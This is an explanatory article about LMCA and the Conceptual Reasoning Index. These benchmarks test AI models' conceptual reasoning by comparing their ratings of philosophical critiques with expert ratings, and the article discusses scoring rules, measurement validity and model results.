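# Testing AI systems' conceptual ability by how well they predict expert judgments

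## What is a judgment-prediction task, and why is one used to test conceptual ability?

In a judgment-prediction task, researchers collect judgments from human experts, ask an AI model for the same judgments, and measure how closely the two match. Most benchmarks for AI models have an answer key, so software can check whether the model solved an equation or repaired a program. Many questions in philosophy, decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and AI safety have no answer key, so researchers use judgment-prediction tasks to test models on them.

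*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of expert-rated critiques. In one item, a short text called the "position" gives an argument meant to derive a moral "ought" from plain facts. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look like statements of fact.

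Two critiques of this argument sound about equally good, but the second is wrong. According to the first, the trick is in the second premise, which is already a moral claim because if everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she thinks someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. According to the second, the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact about her whatever the belief concerns. On a scale from 0 to 1, three experts gave the good critique 0.95, 1 and 1, and the bad one 0, 0 and 0.05. A model does well on the pair if it also ranks the good critique above the bad one. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave the bad critique 0.9, on the grounds that the first premise "smuggles in normative content".

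Aunt Dahlia is an easy case because a careful reader can more or less work out who is right. Elsewhere in the dataset, four experts read a critique of approval voting (a system in which voters may back as many candidates as they like) and rated it between 0.27 and 0.35. No proof shows that 0.3 is the correct number, so a model is scored on how close it comes to the judgments these experts reached after careful reading. TASTE, the AI Safety Taste Evaluation, uses experts' preferences between safety research proposals instead of ratings.

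### Questions without an answer key

Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method exists for settling it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is one example. The truth of the Riemann hypothesis is unknown, but it isn't a conceptual question because mathematicians agree that a proof would settle it. Whether a given chemical causes cancer isn't one either, because toxicologists know which studies to run, even though they may be slow and expensive.

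The first property concerns access to an answer, so a question can have it whether or not an answer exists. A forecast about the far future, for example, has a true answer that will eventually be known, but too late for anyone who has to plan now. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, an earlier announcement of the dataset, therefore includes far-future forecasts and many AI safety questions among its examples, alongside philosophy. The second property excludes pure matters of taste, on which argument makes no progress.

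Many fields involve both kinds of question. Voting theorists, for example, can use mathematics to determine whether a set of axioms is consistent, but they face conceptual questions when deciding whether one of those axioms captures what people mean by "fair" and which properties a voting rule should have.

### Why test this ability in particular

Conceptual ability matters partly because it could help reduce risks from AI. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues argue in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) that once models can do risk-reducing work at the level of human experts, AI output in the area might dwarf what unassisted humans produce. If so, a lot depends on how early models become useful for working out how to align and govern AI, or how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems, relative to when they acquire dangerous capabilities. Much of that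 work gets no practical feedback from experiment, so whoever does it has to rely on argument. Developers who want to improve this ability selectively must first be able to measure it. The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI) is a weighted average of three benchmarks built for that purpose, with LMCA weighted most heavily at 60%.

There is also reason to expect models to lag here, because current training relies on abundant data and reliable feedback. In mathematics and programming, a developer can let a model attempt millions of problems, check each answer automatically, and adjust the model towards whatever worked. No automatic checker exists for an argument about free will. The 2026 announcement cites the *Frontier Risk Report* by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The report found AI agents significantly worse than human experts in judgment and reliability, but exceptionally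 strong on problems where progress is easy to verify.

The 2025 paper by Cooper and colleagues provides more direct evidence. It compared ten pairs of models on LMCA, one model in each pair with "thinking" and one without. Thinking is the long written-out reasoning that developers train mainly on checkable problems. It reduced the error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one, and every gap was smaller than the 95% margin of error on the scores. Their best guess is that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to conceptual issues, but the same result would appear if the models didn't think for long enough about the right things.

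They also worried that training models to please users or to be safe, as companies do, might make the models less willing to question accepted ideas. This mostly did not happen. When they ranked about forty models, the newer and larger ones usually did better, much as they do elsewhere. Scores on the CRI have also risen roughly linearly since late 2024. So "weak" here can only mean weak relative to the same models' mathematics and programming, and the gap could close without anyone working on it specifically.

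### Why rate arguments and not conclusions

Experts have long disagreed about whether utilitarianism is true. If a benchmark of philosophical ability asked models this question and compared their answers with those of a panel of experts, agreement would show only that a model shares the panel's school of thought.

LMCA instead relies on the assumption that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about how good an argument is. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. Bob might reply with a trolley problem, an imagined case in which most people's moral reaction to an act depends on more than its consequences. Or he might reply that utilitarianism fails when the amounts of good at stake are infinite.

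A utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism can agree that both replies are sensible if Alice hasn't already dealt with them. They can also agree that the trolley reply is more central, because it challenges the core of the theory, and that the infinity reply is easier to make watertight, because the trolley reply will always rely on an appeal to intuition.

People judging these objections can agree partly because they know what Alice said. If she had restricted her claim to finite cases, the infinity objection would be nearly irrelevant. If she had already admitted that utilitarianism gives counterintuitive advice and explained why she accepts it, a bare trolley case would lose most of its force. An objection's strength depends on the text it attacks, so LMCA always shows raters a critique together with its position.

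One position in the dataset gives raters little context for judging a critique of it. The position compares choosing a deaf embryo in IVF with deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to "person-affecting" views, on which an act is wrong only if it makes things worse for some particular person. Many people find such views plausible at first, which makes the critique fairly strong, but it is weaker if the serious objections known to philosophers also count. The position text doesn't indicate which standard applies, and the raters did not always agree on how to weigh the two considerations.

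Philosophy offers some evidence for the bet. It has settled few of its big debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks teach those arguments. The team also ran a test in which four to six people independently rated critiques from a set of 52, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument itself. Their ratings ended up within 0.3 of each other on the vast majority of what had been large disagreements. In one case they largely agreed on the strength of a critique while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct, as the bet predicts. But this is a single reported case, among people who work together.

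Three disagreements stayed large. One was over a critique of the position that lack of money doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. According to the critique, it is odd to call only the second person unfree, since both are in the same state. Four raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. How convincing readers find the comparison is closely tied to what they already think about freedom, so disagreement about the conclusion also affects the ratings. Cooper and colleagues claim only that rating arguments reduces subjectivity substantially without eliminating it, which seems about right.

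The method also assumes that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions. This is supported by the fact that people try to reach philosophical conclusions by constructing and weighing arguments. This support is incomplete because a model might rate every objection to utilitarianism perfectly, one at a time, and still be poor at weighing twenty of them against each other.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay about training AI on human values, suggests that asking people "do you prefer A or B?" may get less accurate answers than asking "do you prefer A or B in light of this argument?". The argument in that earlier essay is meant to help people judge A and B, whereas in LMCA the argument itself is judged.

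### An earlier attempt: fast and slow judgments

Researchers tried to predict careful human judgments well before language models were any good at it. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the research organisation Ought, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm could learn from many fast judgments and a few slow ones to predict the slow ones. Machine learning needs a great many examples, but a doctor's considered advice, or a researcher's opinion of a paper after a close read, may take hours to produce, whereas people can make a guess in thirty seconds.

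The team built two tasks. In the first, people judged, without looking anything up, whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the second, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. They gave each answer as a probability. For the quantities, they had 15 seconds to give a first answer, then another 60 to revise it, then another 180. For the political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people supplied about 25,000 judgments.

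An algorithm then had to predict what a given person would answer at the slowest stage. Its score was the mean squared error

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(q,u)\in T}\left[h(q,u,2)-\hat h(q,u,2)\right]^2$$

where $h(q,u,2)$ is the probability that user $u$ finally gave for question $q$, $\hat h$ is the algorithm's prediction of it, and $T$ is the set of question-user pairs held back for the test. Lower is better. These are some of the results when the algorithms could train on all the remaining slow judgments:

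| Predictor | Political statements | Quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best algorithm (a Bayesian linear regression) | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Knows the truth, predicts that everyone states it with certainty | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Knows the truth, predicts the average answer people give | 0.112 | 0.111 |

The best algorithm did better than always guessing 50%, but only slightly better on the political statements. It ignored what the questions said and who was answering them. Evans and colleagues concluded that the dataset had serious limitations. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms of the day could not learn to use the questions' wording.

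In the third row of the table, a predictor with perfect knowledge of the facts did much worse than one that always predicted 50%. It predicted that people would always be certain and correct, but people are unsure and sometimes wrong. Predicting a judgment is therefore a different skill from knowing the answer. Evans and colleagues could see this difference because both of their tasks had a right answer to compare judgments with, but nobody can make that comparison on a conceptual question.

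The 2018 study also had a different aim from a benchmark. Its researchers wanted cheap labels for training an AI system to imitate human deliberation. They connected this with safety because a system that made thousands of human-like slow judgments per second might be very capable while people could still understand it. The predicted judgments were therefore useful in themselves, whereas LMCA uses expert judgments to test AI systems. A test set can be small if it is made carefully enough. LMCA has 2,140 ratings, and even a short critique took a rater 5 to 15 minutes on average, longer than the four and a quarter minutes that participants in the 2018 study had for a "slow" answer about quantities.

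Evans and colleagues also tried a third task, which they mention only in a footnote. They asked researchers how useful particular machine learning papers were for their own work. Predicting their answers would have been a task with no answer key, fairly similar to TASTE, but too few volunteers took part.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Psychologists have long tested for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and researchers who study AI benchmarks have borrowed their terms.

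The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines reliability as the consistency of measurements when someone repeats the procedure. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too much is still reliable. The reliability of expert ratings depends on whether the same expert would give the same rating next month, and whether a second expert would give it too (inter-rater agreement).

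Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability, or "construct", it is meant to measure, which here is conceptual reasoning. A scale that is always off by three kilos is reliable but gets weight wrong, and a reliable test that measured something else entirely would be worse. The classic statement of the idea is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which also describes kinds of validity that are easier to check. When an independent measure of success exists, the paper notes, testers can give people the test, obtain the other measure for the same people, and compute the correlation. This is called predictive validity if success is measured after the test. Construct validity becomes the pressing issue when no single measure of success is adequate.

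Makers of AI benchmarks often don't show that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of this property, called construct validity, and 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others of its kind.

That comparison checks convergent validity, which means that tests of the same ability should agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together to some degree. Discriminant validity means that a test should agree less with tests of different abilities. A mathematics test that ranks models exactly as a vocabulary test does may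 be measuring something more general than mathematics.

AI benchmarks often do badly on this second half. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were nearly indistinguishable, because a single underlying ability predicted models' answers on both about as well as two separate abilities did. Sharing a scoring format was also a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than claiming to measure the same thing.

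BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, shows how a test can measure something other than what it is meant to measure. A typical item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Consistent with this, models' accuracy on BBQ tracks their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

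Discriminant validity is a bigger concern for LMCA than convergent validity. Its ranking of models closely matches their general capability, which suggests that the ratings aren't arbitrary but is much less reassuring about whether LMCA measures a distinct skill that developers could improve ahead of the rest. Desai and colleagues caution that their own analysis doesn't separate out general ability, which may drive scores on many benchmarks at once. Poor separation between two tests is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that either test is bad.

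Predictive validity matters most for Cooper and colleagues' purpose. It would mean that models with higher scores go on to do better conceptual research, for example by finding objections that experts had missed or writing analyses that change a research plan. Agreement with experts on existing critiques is at best indirect evidence of that.

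## How does the LMCA benchmark score models' ratings of arguments?

Researchers test a model on LMCA one critique at a time, showing it the critique and the position it criticizes. The standard prompt in the 2025 paper by Cooper and colleagues includes a short guide to the rating scale. A critique earns 1 if it refutes the argument and is otherwise of high quality, 0.5 if it raises a serious problem without a very obvious answer, and 0 if it raises no real problem or makes no sense. The model reasons step by step in writing, then gives its rating as a number.

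There are several ways to compare a model's ratings with the experts', and the choice can change which model scores better. One model may put the critiques in nearly the right order while rating all of them far too high. Another may get fairly close to the experts' numbers just by rating everything low, because the average critique in the dataset is weak. In the 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues weren't sure which measure was best, and the Conceptual Reasoning Index now uses one they had mentioned only in passing.

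### Two versions of the dataset

Published figures for LMCA come from two versions of the dataset. The paper, dated September 2025 but not posted to a preprint server until July 2026, describes the smaller version. Cooper and colleagues announced the larger version together with the index in August 2026.

| | 2025 paper | August 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
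| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |

The older version has 1,458 ratings, and the newer version has 1,461 critiques. These counts are easy to confuse, especially because the announcement calls critiques "arguments". The average number of critiques per position rose from about 2.2 to 2.6. This helps because researchers can check a model's ordering of critiques only where a position has at least two, and 163 of the 442 positions in the older version had just one.

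One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the older version and all but 16 of the 1,461 in the newer one. The next most active rater, Caspar Oesterheld, had rated 211 by the time of the paper. The newer version has 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 critiques, over half, have only one rating. LMCA therefore largely measures agreement with Cooper, although the other experts agree with her more closely than models do.

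Researchers have to request access to the dataset. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* explains that when the team first offered to share part of it, only a small minority of the items were about AI safety or decision theory, the fields the team especially cared about. Scores on the early dataset therefore mostly reflect how models judge arguments about other subjects. The team planned to raise the share of items from those two fields.

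### Where the positions and critiques come from

A position can be anything from a one-line claim to an essay of many pages. In the older version, Cooper and colleagues took 168 positions from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework, and 28 from other datasets. They wrote another 27 by hand, and language models wrote most of the text of another 68. The other datasets include transcripts of competitive debates, a few machine-translated from Catalan.

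Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. The team had models generate many critiques and asked its best judge models to rate them all. It then picked out critiques on which the judges disagreed, because at least one judge must be wrong each time. It also took some that the judges rated highly, including some that didn't deserve the high ratings. People made the final selection by hand, looking for varied and interesting critiques.

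This procedure avoids filling the dataset with critiques that any model can judge. It also means the model-written critiques aren't a random sample of what models write, so a model's error on LMCA probably overstates how often it would misjudge an ordinary critique. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how reliable any one model is.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an August 2026 post from the LMCA project, gives a possible example of the selection's effect. Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, gave an average rating of 0.72 to 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or less, and 0.62 to 42 equally weak critiques by humans. The model may overrate fluent writing, or the difference may come from the selection, which favoured weak critiques that judge models overrate. The post describes this selection pressure as fairly weak,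 since nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

### The seven ratings

Experts rate each critique on seven dimensions, all from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
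| Clarity | How well a reader can pin down its meaning after some effort |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength can be understood in terms of belief. Suppose a position is that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and that Z follows from either of them, so Z is 75% likely. Someone who learned that X was false would lower their belief in Z from 75% to 50%, a drop of one third. A critique that attacks X therefore has a centrality of about 1/3, whether or not the attack succeeds. Strength measures how far the attack succeeds, so an attack that removes half of a reader's belief in X has a strength of 0.5.

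The rubric's detailed rules for strength give no credit for an appeal to authority, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores 0 as a critique of dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. A complaint that would fit any text, such as that the position doesn't justify its claims, usually gets no credit either. A critique with nine wrong arguments and one correct one should get the same strength times centrality as the correct argument would get alone, but a lower correctness rating, because that rating covers everything in the text. A critique that raises only trivial objections can be perfectly correct and still have almost no effect on the position.

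To get the overall rating, raters multiply strength by centrality, then adjust for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Good writing and insight might raise a critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation surrounded by confused, error-ridden text might get only 0.5.

Raters read positions fairly literally. If a position claims only that the single transferable vote resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post, the objection that the single transferable vote tends to elect extreme candidates has a centrality of 0, because the position never claimed that the system was better overall. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. They also ignore whether they already knew the objection, and ask how much it would change the view of someone who hadn't thought of any objections.

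These conventions are sensible, but another careful reader might choose different ones. The standard prompt from the 2025 paper includes the guide to the overall rating but omits the general rules about literal reading and ambiguity, so some of a model's error under that prompt may come from not knowing the raters' conventions rather than from poor judgment. Cooper and colleagues warn that nobody can properly understand the ratings without the rubric, since a score may not mean what it intuitively seems to.

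### Why strength and centrality count only as a product

Raters often can't tell how to divide the credit between strength and centrality. Suppose a critique correctly argues that approval voting fails some criterion, and also claims that the criterion is extremely important, when in fact it isn't compelling. One rater may take the critique's target to be the claim that approval voting is a good system, which makes the critique central but weak. Another may take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets the criterion, which the critique completely refutes but which isn't important. Both raters have understood the critique, and they agree that it does little to weaken the case for approval voting.

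The same thing happens with the dataset's critique of approval voting. Cooper gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rater gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Their ratings differ on both dimensions, but the products of centrality and strength are close, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave it 0.35 overall.

For this reason, the team scores models on the product of strength and centrality, which estimates how much of the position the critique refutes, and not on either one separately. It also doesn't try to resolve disagreements about strength or centrality alone. The raters kept the two apart in the rubric because thinking about them separately helped them rate critiques and understand each other's ratings.

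### What a model's mistake looks like

The bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument claims that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 gave this critique 0.9. The experts gave it full marks for clarity, because its meaning is obvious, and for centrality, because a moral claim hidden in that premise would ruin the whole argument. But they rated its strength at 0, 0 and 0.1.

The attack fails because someone who thinks morality is an illusion can still accept the first premise, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. But this person can't accept the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, once they know that one of those beliefs is a moral one.

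Opus 4's reasoning came close to this point. It wrote that the first premise describes a belief and is grammatically descriptive, but then concluded that the premise was moral because of what the belief was about, and called this a well-known fallacy. It rated the critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, while the three experts had rated its correctness 0.2, 0 and 0. According to Cooper and colleagues, this was one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, but it was fairly typical in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these failures.

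The 0.9 is clearly a bad rating, but if the model gave the good critique 0.95, it would still have put the two in the right order. The scoring rules differ in how much they penalize the model for the 0.9.

### Scoring the order of critiques

The simplest rule looks only at order. Let $r_i$ be the expert's overall rating of critique $i$ and $\hat r_i$ the model's. For two critiques of the same position, where the expert prefers $i$ to $j$, the loss is

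$$\ell_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat r_i>\hat r_j\\[2pt] \tfrac12 & \text{if } \hat r_i=\hat r_j\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } \hat r_i<\hat r_j\end{cases}$$

The pairwise ranking error is this loss averaged over all pairs for a position, then over positions. A model that always agrees with the expert's order gets 0, and one that guesses gets about 0.5. Apart from its scale, the error is much the same as Kendall's rank correlation, a standard statistic for comparing two orderings.

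Suppose a position has three critiques, which an expert rates 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and a model rates 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The model correctly ranks the first two critiques above the third, but wrongly ranks the second above the first. It gets one of the three pairs wrong, so its error is 1/3.

This rule treats all mistakes alike, which causes trouble when many critiques are nearly equal in quality. For example, a set might contain one good critique that experts rate 0.9 and nine bad ones that they rate between 0 and 0.05. Of the 45 pairs, 36 compare two bad critiques. A model that puts the good critique first and orders the rest at random gets about 18 pairs wrong, for an error of 0.4. A model that puts the good critique last and orders the bad ones perfectly gets only 9 pairs wrong, for an error of 0.2. The second model therefore scores better, even though it ranks the only good critique below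 all the bad ones.

To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues weight each mistake by the gap between the experts' ratings:

$$E_w=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{|P_a|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_a}(r_i-r_j)\,\ell_{ij}$$

Here $A$ is the set of positions, and $P_a$ is the set of pairs for position $a$, each written so that $i$ is the critique the expert prefers. On the set of ten, this weighted pairwise ranking error is below 0.02 for the model that finds the good critique and at least 0.17 for the model that misses it. Weighting also makes sense because small gaps may mean nothing. If an expert rates two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, it isn't clear that a model that ranks them the other way has made a mistake.

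In the example with three critiques, the model's one mistake concerns a pair with a gap of 0.4. Its weighted error is therefore 0.4 divided by 3, or 0.133. If the model had rated the first two critiques equally, it would have lost half of that gap, and its error would have been 0.067. (The formula for ties in the paper has the model's ratings where the experts' should be. Since a tie means that the model's ratings are equal, every tie would then cost nothing. The numerical example beside the formula shows the intention: a tie on the pair rated 0.45 and 0.43 costs 0.01.)

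The highest possible weighted error is the average gap between the experts' ratings, rather than 1. If the model had reversed the order of all three critiques, its error would have been 0.533, the average gap in this example. Guessing gives half of the average gap, so to interpret a weighted error, readers need to know what error random ratings would get on the same data.

Both ranking rules leave out a lot of data because they can't use positions with only one critique. The 2025 ranking of models uses 856 pairs from 255 positions, and many positions had only bad critiques, which makes the result noisy. Averaging by position also gives pairs very unequal influence. The single pair from a position with two critiques counts as much as all 45 pairs together from a position with ten.

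### Scoring the distance from the experts' ratings

An alternative that uses every critique is to measure how far each rating is from the expert's. Statisticians often square the distances before averaging them. On the three critiques above, the model is off by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so its mean squared error is about 0.047.

Squared error, however, rewards a model for rating timidly. Suppose that experts gave every critique either 0 or 1, and that a model can tell which is which 80% of the time. If it also answers 0 or 1, it has a squared error of 0 on four critiques in five and of 1 on the fifth, and so averages 0.2. If it answers 0.17 and 0.83 instead, the average falls:

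$$0.8\times 0.17^2+0.2\times 0.83^2\approx 0.161$$

A model can improve its score by moving every rating towards the middle, without getting any better at telling good critiques from bad. This would be desirable in a forecaster, who should say "80%" when they are right 80% of the time. But a rating of 0.83 on LMCA is meant to measure how good the critique is, not how sure the model is that it is good. A weak enough model scores best by giving almost every critique the same middling rating. In the 2025 tests, only a few frontier models had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every critique the dataset's average rating of a bit over 0.3.

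Unsquared distances don't have this effect in the example, where the bold model averages 0.2 and the timid one about 0.30. But like squared error, they depend on what a model expects critiques to be like in general. Suppose two models can't tell strong critiques from weak ones, and one rates every critique 0.3 while the other rates every critique 0.6. The first will usually look better because weak critiques are common in this dataset, even though the benchmark isn't supposed to measure whether a model expects weak critiques.

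Cooper and colleagues nevertheless used a rule based on distance as their second measure, partly because absolute ratings matter for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a model has written a very strong critique needs a judge whose 0.9 means roughly what an expert's 0.9 means. If the expert's clarity rating is at least 0.5, the "custom weighted loss" is

$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{overall}}+\tfrac{1}{5}D_{\text{product}}+\tfrac{1}{10}\left(D_{\text{clarity}}+D_{\text{correctness}}\right)+\tfrac{1}{20}\left(D_{\text{dead weight}}+D_{\text{single issue}}\right)$$

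Each $D$ is the distance between the expert's and the model's ratings on that dimension, except $D_{\text{product}}$, which is the distance between their values of strength times centrality.

If the clarity rating is below 0.5, only the overall and clarity ratings count, with equal weight. An expert who can't understand a critique can't meaningfully rate its strength or correctness.

On the bad Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 overall, by 0.9 on strength times centrality and by 1 on correctness, and matched her other ratings. Its loss is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73, regardless of how it rates the good critique. Under the weighted ranking rule, its loss on this pair would be zero if it rated the good critique above 0.9, and the full gap of 1 if it rated the good critique lower.

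The three critiques in the running example have only overall ratings. The model's ratings differ from the expert's by 0.2 on average, which would add 0.1 to its custom loss before counting any errors on the other dimensions.

### The correlation now in use

LMCA scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index follow a different rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and republishes the index's results, describes the LMCA score as a Pearson correlation multiplied by 100. The correlation is between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings:

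$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)(\hat r_k-\bar{\hat r})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k(\hat r_k-\bar{\hat r})^2}}$$

A bar marks an average over all the critiques. Random ratings get about 0, and higher is better, unlike the earlier scores, which all measured error.

For the three critiques, the expert's ratings and the model's both average 0.5. The expert's ratings differ from that average by 0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the model's by 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. The numerator of the correlation is 0.04 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.16, and the denominator is the square root of 0.32 × 0.14, or about 0.21. The correlation is about 0.76, which gives a score of 76.

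A model can't raise its correlation by keeping its ratings within a narrow range. If it halved all its ratings, or added 0.2 to each of them, the correlation would still be 0.76. This avoids both problems with squared error, and every critique can count, including those that are the only one for their position. The correlation also partly reflects how badly a model gets an order wrong. If the model had rated the first critique 0.69 instead of 0.6, it would still have put it below the second, and both ranking errors would be unchanged. But the correlation would rise to 0.86, because the model would have come much closer to the right order.

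Scoring by correlation has drawbacks. The 2026 announcement describes a score of 100 as perfect replication of the human ratings, but a model that gave every critique half of the expert's rating would also get 100. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a model's 0.9 means the same as an expert's 0.9. A single correlation over the whole dataset also compares critiques of different positions. A model that couldn't distinguish good and bad critiques of the same position could still gain some points by giving higher ratings to critiques of the kinds of position, or from the kinds of author, that experts tend to rate higher. In 2025, the team suggested that comparisons within a position might be more meaningful and reliable.

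### Different rules rank models differently

The 2025 paper contains model rankings by both the weighted ranking error and the custom loss. These are some of the results (lower is better in both columns):

| Model | Weighted ranking error | Custom weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
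| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.143 | 0.318 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 0.358 |

GPT-5 comes first by both ranking error and custom loss. The top few models are nearly the same under both measures, but the order differs widely further down. Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered critiques much better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its ratings were further from the expert's. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, comes 29th of 42 models by ranking error but 11th of 29 by custom loss, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

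Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a ranking error of 0.174, no better than the 0.173 that random ratings got. Yet it scored better on custom loss than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could clearly tell better critiques from worse ones. The most likely explanation is an effect that Cooper and colleagues warn about, in which a model's ratings are closer to the experts' just because its usual ratings happen to be near the experts' average. The two measures aren't fully comparable, because custom loss also covers other dimensions and uses 933 critiques, many of which the ranking error leaves out. Even so, someone who chose a judge model by custom loss alone might pick one that ranks critiques no better than chance.

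### What models scored in 2025

GPT-5 had a ranking error of 0.080, a bit less than half the error of random ratings. Its lead over the next models was too small to mean much, since o3-pro's error was only 0.003 higher and the 95% margin of error on GPT-5's score was 0.016. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo had an error of 0.158, and GPT-4.1 nano did no better than chance.

With "thinking" switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 improved only from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. The prompt asked every model to think step by step, even with thinking switched off, so the experiment only compared two kinds of written reasoning. The results therefore don't mean that reasoning is useless for judging arguments.

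*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a small evaluation comparing models' ratings with and without reasoning first. Claude Opus 4.8's weighted ranking error was 0.065 when it had to answer immediately and 0.050 when it could reason first. For Qwen 3.6-27B, the errors were 0.108 and 0.100. Reasoning helped both models, and it helped the stronger one more, although two models aren't enough to establish a pattern.

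Some of the improvement from GPT-5's 0.080 to Opus 4.8's 0.050 a year later is probably real, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The later evaluation was small and averaged each model's ratings over three attempts, which removes some of the random variation.

### The index in August 2026

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA with ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and with the capability questions in DTBench, a multiple-choice test of decision theory:

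$$\text{CRI}=0.6\times\text{LMCA}+0.2\times\text{ACCoRD}+0.2\times\text{DTBench}$$

All three parts of the index are scored from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (the highest possible score). On DTBench, for example, guessing gets 40% of the answers right, according to Epoch AI, so 40% accuracy becomes a score of 0 and 98% becomes about 97.

As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6, plus or minus 2.1. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with perfect judgment would score around 91, about 17 points higher. They expect such a model to get only about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings are noisy, and about 100 on the other two parts. With the weights above, this gives 51 + 20 + 20 = 91.

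Models with the same index score can have different LMCA scores. A model with an index score of 73.6 would have an LMCA score of 56 if it were perfect on ACCoRD and DTBench, and a higher one if it lost points on either. The best LMCA scores were still well below 85, but there was little room left to improve on DTBench. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench questions correctly, and a model at that level could gain less than one more index point from DTBench, so any large rise in its index score would have to come from LMCA or ACCoRD.

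Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but not on this one. This is mild evidence that the index measures something besides general ability, although the differences might also come from noise or from how each model handles this type of question. Fable 5's score is hard to interpret because it refused some questions, and the team used Opus 5's answers for those.

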